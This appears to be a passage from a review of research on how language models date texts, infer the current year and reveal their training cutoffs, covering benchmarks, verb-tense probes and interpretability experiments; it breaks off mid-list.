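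Training raised the small model's average score across all four tasks from 0.24 to about 0.65. This was slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 200 times as many parameters, but behind DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size as V3 but reasons before it answers and scored 0.69. DeepSeek-R1 also did best on the month task, with 0.71. If it earned full format bonuses and no penalties, the remaining 0.61 is the score a model would get if every answer were about five months off. Its real average error would be larger, because a few very bad misses affect this score less than they affect an average.

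Three small models without the special training, including the original Qwen, scored about 0.34 on the month task. Always answering December 2019 in the right format would have scored about 0.31 if the articles were spread evenly. These models could evidently format a date as requested but inferred very little about the date from the headline.

### News from after the cutoff

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on events from August 2024 to February 2025, after the models' cutoffs. They trained their small model further on 7,000 real articles from January to July 2024. For the test months, they trained it on articles invented by DeepSeek-V3, to avoid leaking the real news. Their model now scored highest, at 0.78, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 0.75 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.70. The small models without special training scored 0.60 to 0.62.

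All of these scores are higher than the scores for older news because the test covered only seven months, so they don't show that models date unfamiliar events better than familiar ones. Answering "November 2024" to every headline would never be more than three months off and would score at least 0.84 with the format bonuses, which is higher than any model in the test scored.

To give that constant answer, a model would need to know roughly which months were possible. Liu and colleagues' model had some chance to learn this from the invented articles it was trained on, but DeepSeek-R1 had no such training. For these headlines, knowing the approximate present date would have helped the models more than everything they inferred from the text.

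### Recalling the date of a book

A model can sometimes date a work without seeing its text. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, needed dates for the books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library whose catalogue often lacks them. They gave three models only the title and author of each book and asked for the year of writing. They then compared the answers with dates they had researched by hand for 1,054 works.

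GPT-4o was within a year of the right date for 82% of the works, GPT-4 for 74%, and Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, for 63%. The comparison favours GPT-4o because the researchers looked for alternative dates only for the works it got wrong, then counted either date as correct.

These figures are much better than any result for dating prose to the year, but they measure memory for facts about books. Allowing GPT-4o to be off by ten years instead of one raised its score only from 82% to 84%, so most of its errors were larger than a decade. This is consistent with recall, since judging by style would produce many near misses. A model can therefore date a passage almost exactly if it recognises the source, but may be a generation off on a similar passage that it doesn't recognise.

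### Deducing a date from constraints

The tests so far measure how well a model recognises a period or remembers an event. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, tested how well models deduce dates from combined clues. Each of their 600 puzzles lists several facts about a date, and the model has to find every date that satisfies them all.

Here is an invented puzzle in the same style. The date fell in Barack Obama's first term, in a leap year, on a Friday the 13th, in the northern summer. The term ran from January 2009 to January 2013, and its only leap year was 2012. That year had a Friday the 13th in January, April and July. Only July is in summer, so the answer is July 13, 2012.

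Formally, if C(t) is the set of dates on which a constraint t is true, the answer is the overlap of all the sets:

A = C(t₁) ∩ C(t₂) ∩ … ∩ C(tₙ)

Under Bayes' rule, each clue in a deduction has a likelihood of 1 for the dates that fit and 0 for the rest. One wrong fact can therefore eliminate the right date, whereas one misleading word only slightly shifts an estimate based on a text's wording. For example, a model that believed Obama took office in 2013 would rule out 2012 and choose 2016 as the leap year. But deduction can reach an exact day and, like arithmetic with ages and anniversaries, works for dates after the training cutoff.

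Wang and Dong tested 13 models released in 2025, without web search or other tools. GPT-5 did best, finding exactly the right set of dates for 55.3% of the puzzles. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 came second with 36.7%, and the smallest models solved between 3% and 6%. One of the researchers tried 30 puzzles with a web browser and solved about 80% of them.

To separate two sources of error, the researchers rewrote the puzzles, replacing each fact that a model would have to know, such as a president's term, with the dates themselves. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 84.7%. Recalling facts and applying them within the puzzle therefore accounted for about 29 of the 45 percentage points that GPT-5 lost on the original puzzles, and about 15 points were still lost when the dates were given.

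Web search helped every model tested with it, but their scores nearly always stayed below those they got on the rewritten puzzles. Being able to run code made GPT-5 slightly worse on the original puzzles. Models rarely got an answer partly right, as expected if one wrong fact usually ruins the answer. Measures that give credit for finding some of the dates agreed with the all-or-nothing score in 89% of cases.

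The events in the puzzles all happened in 2023 or earlier, before the models came out, and Wang and Dong chose events that are easy to look up. Clues about the present would often be harder to use, because the model has to notice them in a document that wasn't written as a puzzle, and it may need facts from after its training cutoff.

### The tests side by side

The table gives the best result in each test for which a clear figure exists. The last column shows the result of a simple guess or another result for comparison.

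| Test | What the model gets | Resolution | Best result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raihan and Zampieri, CLMET | 100 tokens of text, 1710–1920 | 70 years | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: macro-F1 of 0.93 | Random guess: about 0.33 |
| Underwood and colleagues | Short passages, 1831–1930 | 10 years | Trained DeBERTa: CRPS of 16.7 years | Even forecast over 1700–2029: about 31 years |
| Abdallah and colleagues | Event descriptions, 1987–2007 | 1 year | Trained BERT: 3.51 years off, 20% exact | Always 1997: 5.2 years off, 5% exact |
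| Fittschen and colleagues | Title and author only | 1 year | GPT-4o: 82% within a year | Llama 3.3: 63% |
| Herel and colleagues | Headlines, 2018–2024 | Year, month, day | Gemma 2 27B: 55%, 23%, 2% | Random guess: 14%, 1.2%, 0.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | Headlines and summaries, 2016–2023 | 1 month | DeepSeek-R1: score of 0.71 | Always December 2019: about 0.31 |
| Wang and Dong | List of constraints | 1 day | GPT-5: 55% | One person with a browser: about 80% |

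Herel and colleagues' test shows the effect of resolution most clearly because the model and the headlines stay the same. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 55% for the year to 2% for the day. However, it was about fifty times as likely as random guessing to find the right day, and only about four times as likely to find the right year. It seems to have remembered the dates of a few events very well and had only a vague idea about the rest.

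A model's error in dating old prose is a poor guide to its error in dating news. A classifier can be 20 years off on a passage that contains no names, whereas a headline usually names people and events that the model may have read about many times. An ordinary request to a chat model could resemble either, or have no useful clues.

### Newer models and newer texts

Most of these results come from models that are now two years old or more, and current models would probably do better. The best evidence is indirect. Underwood and colleagues had models write short texts as if in a given year between 1831 and 1930, and used their classifier to check whether the style matched. GPT-4o's texts came out 79 years too modern on average, and those of GPT-4.1, from 2025, came out 27 years too modern. For GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, the average was only 4 years. (Early and late errors partly cancel in these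 averages.)

Writing in the style of 1884 and dating a passage to 1884 are different tasks, but both depend on knowing which wording belongs to which year. The recent models seem to be better at recognising period writing than at producing it. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own failed answers next to the authentic ones, the models picked the authentic text 71% to 84% of the time. A 2026 model would therefore probably score higher on Raihan and Zampieri's test, at least for passages of 50 tokens or more, since ten tokens often do not contain enough evidence for any reader.

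None of these studies had a 2026 model estimate the date of a recent text, and none asked a model to work out the present date from a document or conversation. A high score on old texts would not show how well a model can do this, because a chat model can date a pasted article perfectly and still be years off about the present. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* describes a similar problem with manuscripts. A program that sees only the words would date a first-century copy of Homer by Homer's language, and so place it centuries too early.

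The tests also limit the possible answers in a way that real use does not. Raihan and Zampieri's models chose from a list, and Abdallah and colleagues' predictor could answer only with a year from 1987 to 2007. For an event in 2007, the predictor's only possible error was to guess too early. Similarly, a model that treats the end of its training data as the last possible date will guess too early for every text written after its cutoff. The average error over a whole test set does not reveal this bias.

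## Which year a model assumes when it is not told

OLMo2-1B is a small open model with training data up to December 2023. It uses verb tenses as if the present were 2023, but before fine-tuning it gives 2011 on average when prompted for the current year. When prompted for the latest holder of a title, such as the Nobel Peace Prize, it and the larger OLMo2-7B usually name an earlier holder. Van Adrichem and colleagues, who ran these tests, conclude that language models have no consistent notion of the current year.

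### The year at which verb tense changes

The verb tense test works because people writing in English mostly use the past tense for years that are over, and a model learns this pattern from its training text.

For each year from 1950 to 2050, the researchers gave a model a prompt such as "In 1950 there" and read off the probability of each possible next word. They added the probabilities of "was" and "were" to get a figure for the past, and those of "is", "are" and "will" to get one for the present and future. The *associative current year* is the first year *y* for which

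P(past | "In *y* there") < P(present or future | "In *y* there")

In an invented example, a model gives past verbs 55% of the probability and present and future verbs 40% after "In 2022 there", but 42% and 53% after "In 2023 there". The associative current year is then 2023. The test groups present and future verbs together because a present verb can also describe the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs together received more than 90% of the probability on average in all 13 base models, so ignoring other words loses little.

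The result does not depend on this exact wording. The researchers tried six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and counted a long list of verbs from a dictionary. They also tried 12 sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019". Both the past-tense and present-tense versions became more probable as the year approached the training cutoff, and much less probable after it.

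Across the 13 models, the tense test missed by an average of 0.85 years, or 0.75 years when the prompt included a month. An older method, which finds the month whose version of Wikipedia a model predicts best (its lowest *perplexity*), missed by an average of 2.71 years. The tense test's advantage comes almost entirely from the newer models. For the five models with a 2020 cutoff, the perplexity method was six months early every time, and the tense test with months missed by about three months on average. For the eight with a 2023 cutoff, the perplexity method was between three and just over five years early, while the tense test with months came within nine months for seven of them. The exception was OLMo2-7B, which missed by 61 months. Adding the month seems to have caused most of that error, because the model was only one year late when the prompt gave just a year.

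The researchers could also trace the associative current year to its source in the OLMo2 models, because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. Training on general text had two stages, a large one on web pages and a smaller one on selected higher-quality text. In samples from both stages, the researchers counted verbs that followed the exact phrase "In [year] there". They also counted the five verbs in any sentence that contained "in [year]", then applied the same crossover rule to both sets of counts.

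| | Large first stage | Smaller second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' associative years stayed fairly steady within each stage and moved forward at the boundary between stages, as the counts did. The mix of tenses in the most recent training text therefore seems to determine the year.

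### The year a model gives when asked

The *declarative current year* is the year a model names when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it with ten prompts, taking the most probable year in each reply and averaging the results. Base models only continue text, so they received openings such as "Today, the year is". Instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned on sample requests and good replies, received questions such as "As of today, what is the year?"

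| Version of OLMo2-1B | Year given | Standard deviation across prompts | Average probability of the chosen year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2011 | 15 years | 6% |
| After the developer's instruction tuning | 2023 | 0 | 60% |
| After the researchers' own instruction tuning | 2023 | 0 | 48% |
| The same, without examples containing years | 2021 | 0 | 19% |

The base model's answers varied too widely for their average of 2011 to be good evidence of the year it assumes. An opening such as "Write a story. Story: The year is" could reasonably continue with any year. The base version of OLMo2-7B gave 2016, with less variation, and also moved to 2023 after instruction tuning.

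Instruction tuning could have this effect by teaching a model to answer questions or by exposing it to the years in the sample replies, most often 2023 in this case. To separate the two, the researchers removed every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model still gave a single year every time, but that year was 2021 and its probability was much lower. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent. The model presumably got 2021 from its base model, because the tuning data no longer contained any years.

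In a second experiment, the researchers kept all the examples but added a constant to every four-digit number, making eight versions with shifts from −35 to +200. The declarative year shifted by exactly the same amount in seven versions and was off by one in the other. The model trained on the +200 version gave 2223. A developer who reuses old instruction data could accidentally make a new model give too early a year in the same way.

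Evidence on larger chat models is informal. For its *AI Roundtable Poll* (2026), the software vendor Opper asked ten models on March 27, 2026 to pick the current year from 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027. Five picked 2024 and two picked 2025, so every wrong answer was too early. Of the three that picked 2026, o3 cited a date at the top of the conversation and Sonar Reasoning Pro cited web pages. Each model answered only once, so the evidence is weak.

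A wrong default year can also interfere with other work. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, quotes reasoning from a programming task in which the model described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and suggested that the user's clock was wrong. When the user objected, Gemini apologised but still placed April 3, 2025 about a year in the future.

### The year implied by the facts a model recalls

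To infer the date from officeholders or events, a model needs to connect facts with years. Tests that use verb tense or a direct question don't measure this, so Van Adrichem and colleagues added two fact-based tests and ran both on the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B.

The first used 18 recurring titles and events, among them the Winter Olympics, the British prime minister and Merriam-Webster's word of the year, each phrased three ways, for 54 prompts per model. A base model had to complete a sentence such as "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in the city of", and a tuned model had to answer the matching question. The researchers worked out by hand when each answer would have been right. "PyeongChang", for example, implies a present between 2018 and 2021. They counted an answer as current if it was right at some point in 2023, the year of the cutoff.

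The base models gave the current answer for 4% of the prompts, a real but older one for 81%, and an invented one for the other 15%. The tuned models gave the current answer for 25%, invented one for 5%, and refused to answer 54%. The years implied by the tuned models' answers varied less and were closer to the cutoff than those implied by the base models' answers. No model's answers clustered around one year.

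*Set the Clock*, an earlier study by Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), found a similar lag in a much larger model. They collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked the questions without a date and scored the replies against the correct answers for each year. Meta's LLaMA2, with 70 billion parameters and a cutoff of September 2022, matched the answers for 2019 best. Its F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) was 17.2 out of 100 for 2022, but 55.9 when the correct answer for any year counted, so many of its answers had once been correct but were out of date. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recent facts appear less often in the training data. This makes sense because a 2022 champion would have had only a few months of coverage by the cutoff, while a 2019 champion would have had years.

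Fine-tuning can change the year a model assumes, even when the training data doesn't mention a date. Fine-tuning LLaMA2 on 5,000 questions with answers that were correct in 2022 raised its score for 2022 to 27.9 on other questions. Fine-tuning on 2010 answers raised its score for 2010 to as much as 2.8 times the original. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not move the model towards recent answers, so practice with the question format cannot explain the gain. The model had learned from undated facts to answer other questions as of the same period.

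When a prompt implies a date, the facts are in the text and the model is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues report that sample questions with answers from the target year also help in this setting. Their main prompting result, a score of 27.4, combines five such samples with the words "as of year 2022", so it doesn't show how much the samples contributed.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' other fact-based test comes closer to that case. They repeated the tense test but replaced the year with the names of 29 events from 2010 to 2028, for example "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". If the models connected each event with its date, present and future verbs should have become more likely for events near or after the end of 2023. They did not clearly become more likely in any of the four models. The past tense dominated even for the 2028 Olympics, and more strongly after instruction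 tuning.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only seven of the events took place after the cutoff, and a model trained on data up to 2023 could not have learned the dates of some of them, such as the release of DeepSeek's model in 2025. The prompts for the US elections of 2016 and 2024 are identical ("the US presidential election campaign won by Trump"), so they could not have produced different tenses. The wording may also favour the past tense, because "During the …, there" often begins a story about something that is over. A model could continue with "was" even if it could correctly give 2028 as the year of the Los Angeles Olympics.

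Stronger models can also fail to apply the present date to a question. GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question in the title of a LessWrong forum post, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* It also answered "Yes" when asked if any mammoths were still alive in December, and named Adolf Hitler as the ruler of Germany on December 7. A person would normally take "December" to mean the most recent one, but GPT-4.1 seems to have taken the period from the subject of the question (its focus time). The author saw the same behaviour in GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but ran few systematic tests. The questions also required a one-word or name-only answer, which left no room to reason about the year.

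The OLMo2 results may not hold for the largest current models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B are much smaller, and in Herel and colleagues' main test the smallest model did much worse than the best one. LLaMA2's three-year lag suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem, but LLaMA2 is an old model.

### How models represent the year internally

A model could use the same stored year to choose a verb tense and to answer direct questions about what year it is. To check whether OLMo2-7B does this, van Adrichem and colleagues looked at its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

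The researchers searched for a single direction in the model's activations that carries the information about verb tense. For example, they could run a prompt with the year 1985 but replace its value along a direction with the value from a prompt with the year 2035. If the next verb changes from "was" to "will", the model uses that direction to choose the tense. They used an algorithm to search for the best direction on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000, and tested it on 1,024 other pairs.

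The search found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction gave the intended tense in 14% of pairs, which is the share in which both years called for the same tense. The search found nothing usable in a network with random weights, so the direction reflects something the model learned. The direction also worked with numbers from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789 is". Swapping these in succeeded over 90% of the time in several early layers, but only 35% at layer 22. Apparently, the early layers treat any number that looks like a year as one, and later layers take account of the context.

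The researchers then switched off five layers at a time for one token and measured how much the output changed. For verb tense, the early layers at the year and the later layers at the final word had the most effect. For the declarative year, they tried four kinds of prompt, which asked for either the current year or today's date, as a question or as text to complete. The first token often had the largest effect, whatever word it was. The other important tokens and layers differed between the four kinds of prompt, so the researchers found no shared mechanism.

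The researchers used only one fairly crude method to look for a mechanism, so they may have missed one. They don't report searching for a declarative direction like the one for tense. Their attempts to edit the model, described below, are better evidence that the two years are separate.

Other work on time inside language models mostly concerns the dates of things that a text mentions. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that a linear formula could extract dates from activations almost as well as a small neural network. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, identified a few *attention heads* (components that pass information between tokens) that matter for facts tied to a year. Disabling two of them in a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 lowered the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for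 such facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for facts that don't change.

These heads responded to "In 2004" and also to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", which only implies 2004. A model can therefore sometimes use an event as a date. The results may differ from those for the 29 events because the Athens prompt makes it much clearer that a year is needed than "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" does.

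Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for the present itself. They had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Their hypothesis was that models compare years by their distance from a reference year *R*, on a logarithmic scale:

distance(*i*, *j*) = | ln|*R* − *i*| − ln|*R* − *j*| |

This version applies to two years on the same side of *R*. If *R* is 2025, the distance between 2015 and 2020 is 0.69, while the distance between 1915 and 1920 is 0.05. Neighbouring years should therefore seem more different the closer they are to *R*. For most of the models, this formula predicted the ratings better than two alternatives that ignored the present.

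To estimate *R*, Li and colleagues looked for the five-year window with the lowest similarity between years. Five models had a fairly clear one: 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama 3.1-70B. They warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates, and they set *R* to 2025 when comparing the formulas. It is hard to accept that Llama 3.1-70B assumes the present is 2010, because the smaller Llama 3.1-8B changes verb tense at 2022.

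### Attempts to change the assumed year

The easiest way to change the year a model assumes is to state a different one. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is [year]" in the system prompt, using every year from 1900 to 2250, and counted how often each measure exactly matched the stated year. They tested OLMo2-1B with ordinary instruction tuning and with tuning that included a year in the system prompt, then extended the test to other models. The table shows a selection of the results.

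| Model | Declarative year matches | Associative year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, ordinary tuning | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo2-1B, tuned with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Practice with a system prompt made OLMo2-1B much better at repeating the stated year, but hardly affected its verb tense. Its associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whether the prompt gave the year as 1900 or 2250. Changing the date in a system prompt may therefore change the year a model gives without changing everything that depends on the year. Qwen3.5-27B did best on verb tense, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

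However, the low percentages exaggerate the practical problem. Most of the 351 target years are decades or centuries from the present, and a miss of one year counts as a failure. Real system prompts usually give a date within a few years of the training cutoff. OLMo2-1B's associative year was 2020 when the prompt gave the year as 2017, and 2029 when the prompt gave it as 2029.

The researchers also tried to change the year through training, without stating it in the prompt. They measured the declarative and associative years in the eight models tuned on shifted data. They then edited the weights of OLMo2-1B, using one method to change its answer about the current year and another to change the years it connects with each tense. Each cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

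| Target year | Tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the declarative year | Edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
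| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it targeted and left the other near 2022. If the model used one stored current year for both tasks, changing that year should have affected both.

Tuning on shifted years did not really shift the models' verb tenses to a new present for 2041 and 2058, although it appears to have worked on both measures. The associative year records only the first crossover. When the researchers scored how well the verbs fitted the target over the whole range from 1900 to 2250, the fit for these two models was worse than if past and non-past verbs had been equally likely in every year.

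Verb tense may resist change because the evidence for it is spread widely through the training text. A model has read about past years in the past tense many times, and one line in a system prompt does little to offset that. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines why models arrange years along a smooth curve and months in a circle, and traces these shapes to how often words appear together. The shapes survived even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because a month also affects which other words appear around it. Van Adrichem and colleagues see their result as consistent with this.

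Changing a model's activations as it writes can shift it to another period more thoroughly, but only roughly. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated how activations differ between modern writing and writing from earlier eras, then added that difference as the model produced text (*Time Travel Engine*). Qwen2.5-14B began to write "thou" and mostly mentioned people and things that existed in the target era, though about 26% of those it mentioned came from later. The English eras each span two to seven centuries, and An and colleagues note that their method smooths over changes at the level of single events, so it can't be expected to move a model from 2025 to 2026.

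## How sharply models separate content from before and after their cutoff

A model that recognises a text as newer than its training cutoff can conclude that the present is also later than the cutoff. This depends on three abilities, and a model may have some without the others. *Knowledge* is the ability to correctly answer questions about events before the cutoff. *Self-knowledge* is the ability to tell which facts it knows, and therefore roughly where its knowledge ends. *Recognition* is the ability to tell that a text comes from after the cutoff.

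*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 failed to recognise its own knowledge. When asked for Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, the model picked the right figure, $55.51, but labelled its answer a guess.

Most studies measure knowledge, because this requires only a set of dated questions with known answers. Fewer measure self-knowledge, and the evidence on recognition is mostly indirect.

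### Finding the cutoff with news questions

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They wanted questions that nobody could answer reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. Asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 did not meet this standard.

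The models could answer or write "I don't know". Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each reply with the correct answer and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points. Its scores for a sample of 500 questions agreed well with those of two human raters.

An algorithm called PELT then looked for dates at which the average score changed. It divides the sequence of scores into stretches so as to minimise

misfit within the stretches + penalty × number of cuts

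The penalty keeps the algorithm from adding a cut for every short run of wrong answers. The algorithm doesn't require a preset number of cuts, so it can find one drop, several or none.

Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a fairly sharp edge. It averaged 1.67 points until November 2024. The algorithm made one cut in that month and another six weeks later, and the share of questions that the model refused to answer rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 had two widely separated steps:

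| Period of the events | Mean score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer data. This is possible, but 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a step in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. The step may instead appear because the questions get harder at that point, or because a web collection that many developers use contains less text from then on.

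If a refusal scores zero, Claude averaged about 1.75 points on the questions it answered both before and after February 2023, so the first step, at that date, consists almost entirely of extra refusals. Claude may have known fewer of the later events or been less willing to answer, and the scores cannot separate these explanations. In December 2024, Claude answered far fewer questions and its answers were much worse. That date is therefore a much better estimate of its cutoff, and it is within a month of the declared one.

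Small models' scores drop less sharply at the cutoff. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters averaged only 0.36 on questions from before its measured cutoff and 0.14 on later ones. It knew less about recent news than the 27-billion-parameter version, but it refused just 12.6% of the later questions, compared with 46.1% for the larger model.

### What models report about their own cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues also asked the models for their cutoffs. The table shows some of the results, with every step the algorithm found.

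| Model | Declared cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
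| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

Models mostly report cutoffs that are too early. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reported September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff and nearly three years before its declared one. September 2021 is also the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS-120B may have picked up the date from text written by or about ChatGPT. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead reported a date three months later than its last measured step.

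A model that adds a typical delay to its self-reported cutoff would carry this error into its estimate of the present date. With Grok-4's answer, the estimate would start a year early. The verb tense test by van Adrichem and colleagues, which doesn't require the model to give a date, came within about ten months of the cutoff on average.

Newer models may do better. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, the engineer Shrivu Shankar (2026) asked 2026 models for today's date and compared their replies with cutoffs estimated from their knowledge of events. He found that the two were fairly closely correlated. The comparison leaves out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API adds the actual date to every request, even when the developer hasn't written one.

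### Claiming to know and knowing

Qian and colleagues built a test called FinDendro to compare a model's knowledge of facts with its awareness of whether it knows them. The test contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering month-end share prices, Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, and monthly economic figures such as inflation. In one prompt, the model had to choose the right value, usually from four options. Another prompt listed every value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing.

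Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model could often choose correctly by repeating the previous value. The researchers removed the 47% of numerical facts for which this works. They also gave interest rate rises, cuts and holds equal weight, because "unchanged" was the right answer in 78% of months. After these changes, 1,340 facts remained for measuring knowledge, and guessing would score about 27% on them.

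GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know the answer and 61% of the time when it said it did not.

These figures probably make GPT-5's self-knowledge look worse than it is. Someone who vaguely remembers that Intel traded in the mid-fifties could pick $55.51 from a list and still truthfully say they didn't know the price. The gap between how often GPT-5 was right and how often it claimed to know the answer was largest for share prices, at 59% versus 5%. It was small for interest rate decisions, which have only three possible outcomes and receive far more press coverage.

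The researchers defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its average for 2015 to 2020. They defined the end of its claims to know the tested facts similarly, with a threshold of half its claim rate for those years. GPT-5's knowledge and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its declared cutoff. Llama 3.3-70B's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021, but its claims continued until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters longer. GPT-4o's claims outlasted its knowledge by one quarter, or by six with a lower threshold.

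A model could treat its lack of knowledge about an event as a sign that the event happened after its cutoff. The table uses each model's measured boundary to show how well this would work.

| Model | Said it did not know: facts before the boundary | Right on those | Said it did not know: facts after the boundary | Right on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
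| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

With this rule, GPT-5 would catch practically all of the later facts but would wrongly label 46% of the earlier ones as new. The test had 1,109 facts from before the boundary and 231 from after it, so only about 31% of the facts that GPT-5 reported as unknown were actually new. Reporting a fact as known is much better evidence of its age, because GPT-5 did this for almost none of the later facts. A fact it reports as known is almost certainly old.

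Even this overstates what GPT-5 could do with an ordinary document, because every question named the month. GPT-5 may have denied knowing a figure for March 2025 simply because that month is later than its own estimate of its cutoff. If a report gave an inflation figure without a date, GPT-5 would have to recognise that the figure itself was unfamiliar. The denials also depend on the prompt, since telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date nearly eliminated them without reducing its accuracy.

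### Measured cutoffs of 2026 models

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured models' cutoffs by giving them a month and asking which way the market went. A model's measured cutoff is the last month for which it recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. For the 12 models that did better than guessing, the cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025.

Seven of these models had declared cutoffs. The measured cutoff was earlier than the declared one for five of them, the same for one and a month later for one. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, six months before its declared cutoff of December 2025. Claude Sonnet 5's was three months early, even compared with the date up to which Anthropic calls its knowledge reliable. The two Gemini 2.5 models had measured cutoffs seven to eight months early.

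Shankar used multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia's lists of daily events, with eight options each. Knowledge of events seemed to stop around the end of December 2025 for Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards, and around the end of February 2026 for the GPT-5.6 family. Claude Opus 5 has a declared cutoff of May 2026, but it did no better on recent events than Claude models with a declared cutoff of January 2026. Questions about software versions gave the same result. Anthropic may have included some text from the spring of 2026 in the training data, but too little for the model to learn what happened.

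A model's knowledge may also extend up to a few months past its declared cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), and its answers may still deny any knowledge of that period. The release date is a safer upper limit on its knowledge, unless someone adds newer information to the system prompt.

The measured cutoff depends on the kind of fact as well as the model. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B both have a declared cutoff of December 2023. Llama 3.1's measured cutoff on Jia's market questions is the same month. On the news questions in LLMLagBench, the last step for both models is in September 2023, and on the financial figures in FinDendro, Llama 3.3's knowledge ends in mid-2021. Thousands of pages may report a major news event, but few mention the average exchange rate for a particular month. A model can therefore recognise the name of a new prime minister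 but fail to detect that a price in the same document is out of date.

A single date also hides how gradual the decline is. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measure its width with 9,000 financial questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit a line with three parts to a model's monthly accuracy:

- a high level *H* up to month *S*
- a straight decline from *H* to *L* between months *S* and *B*
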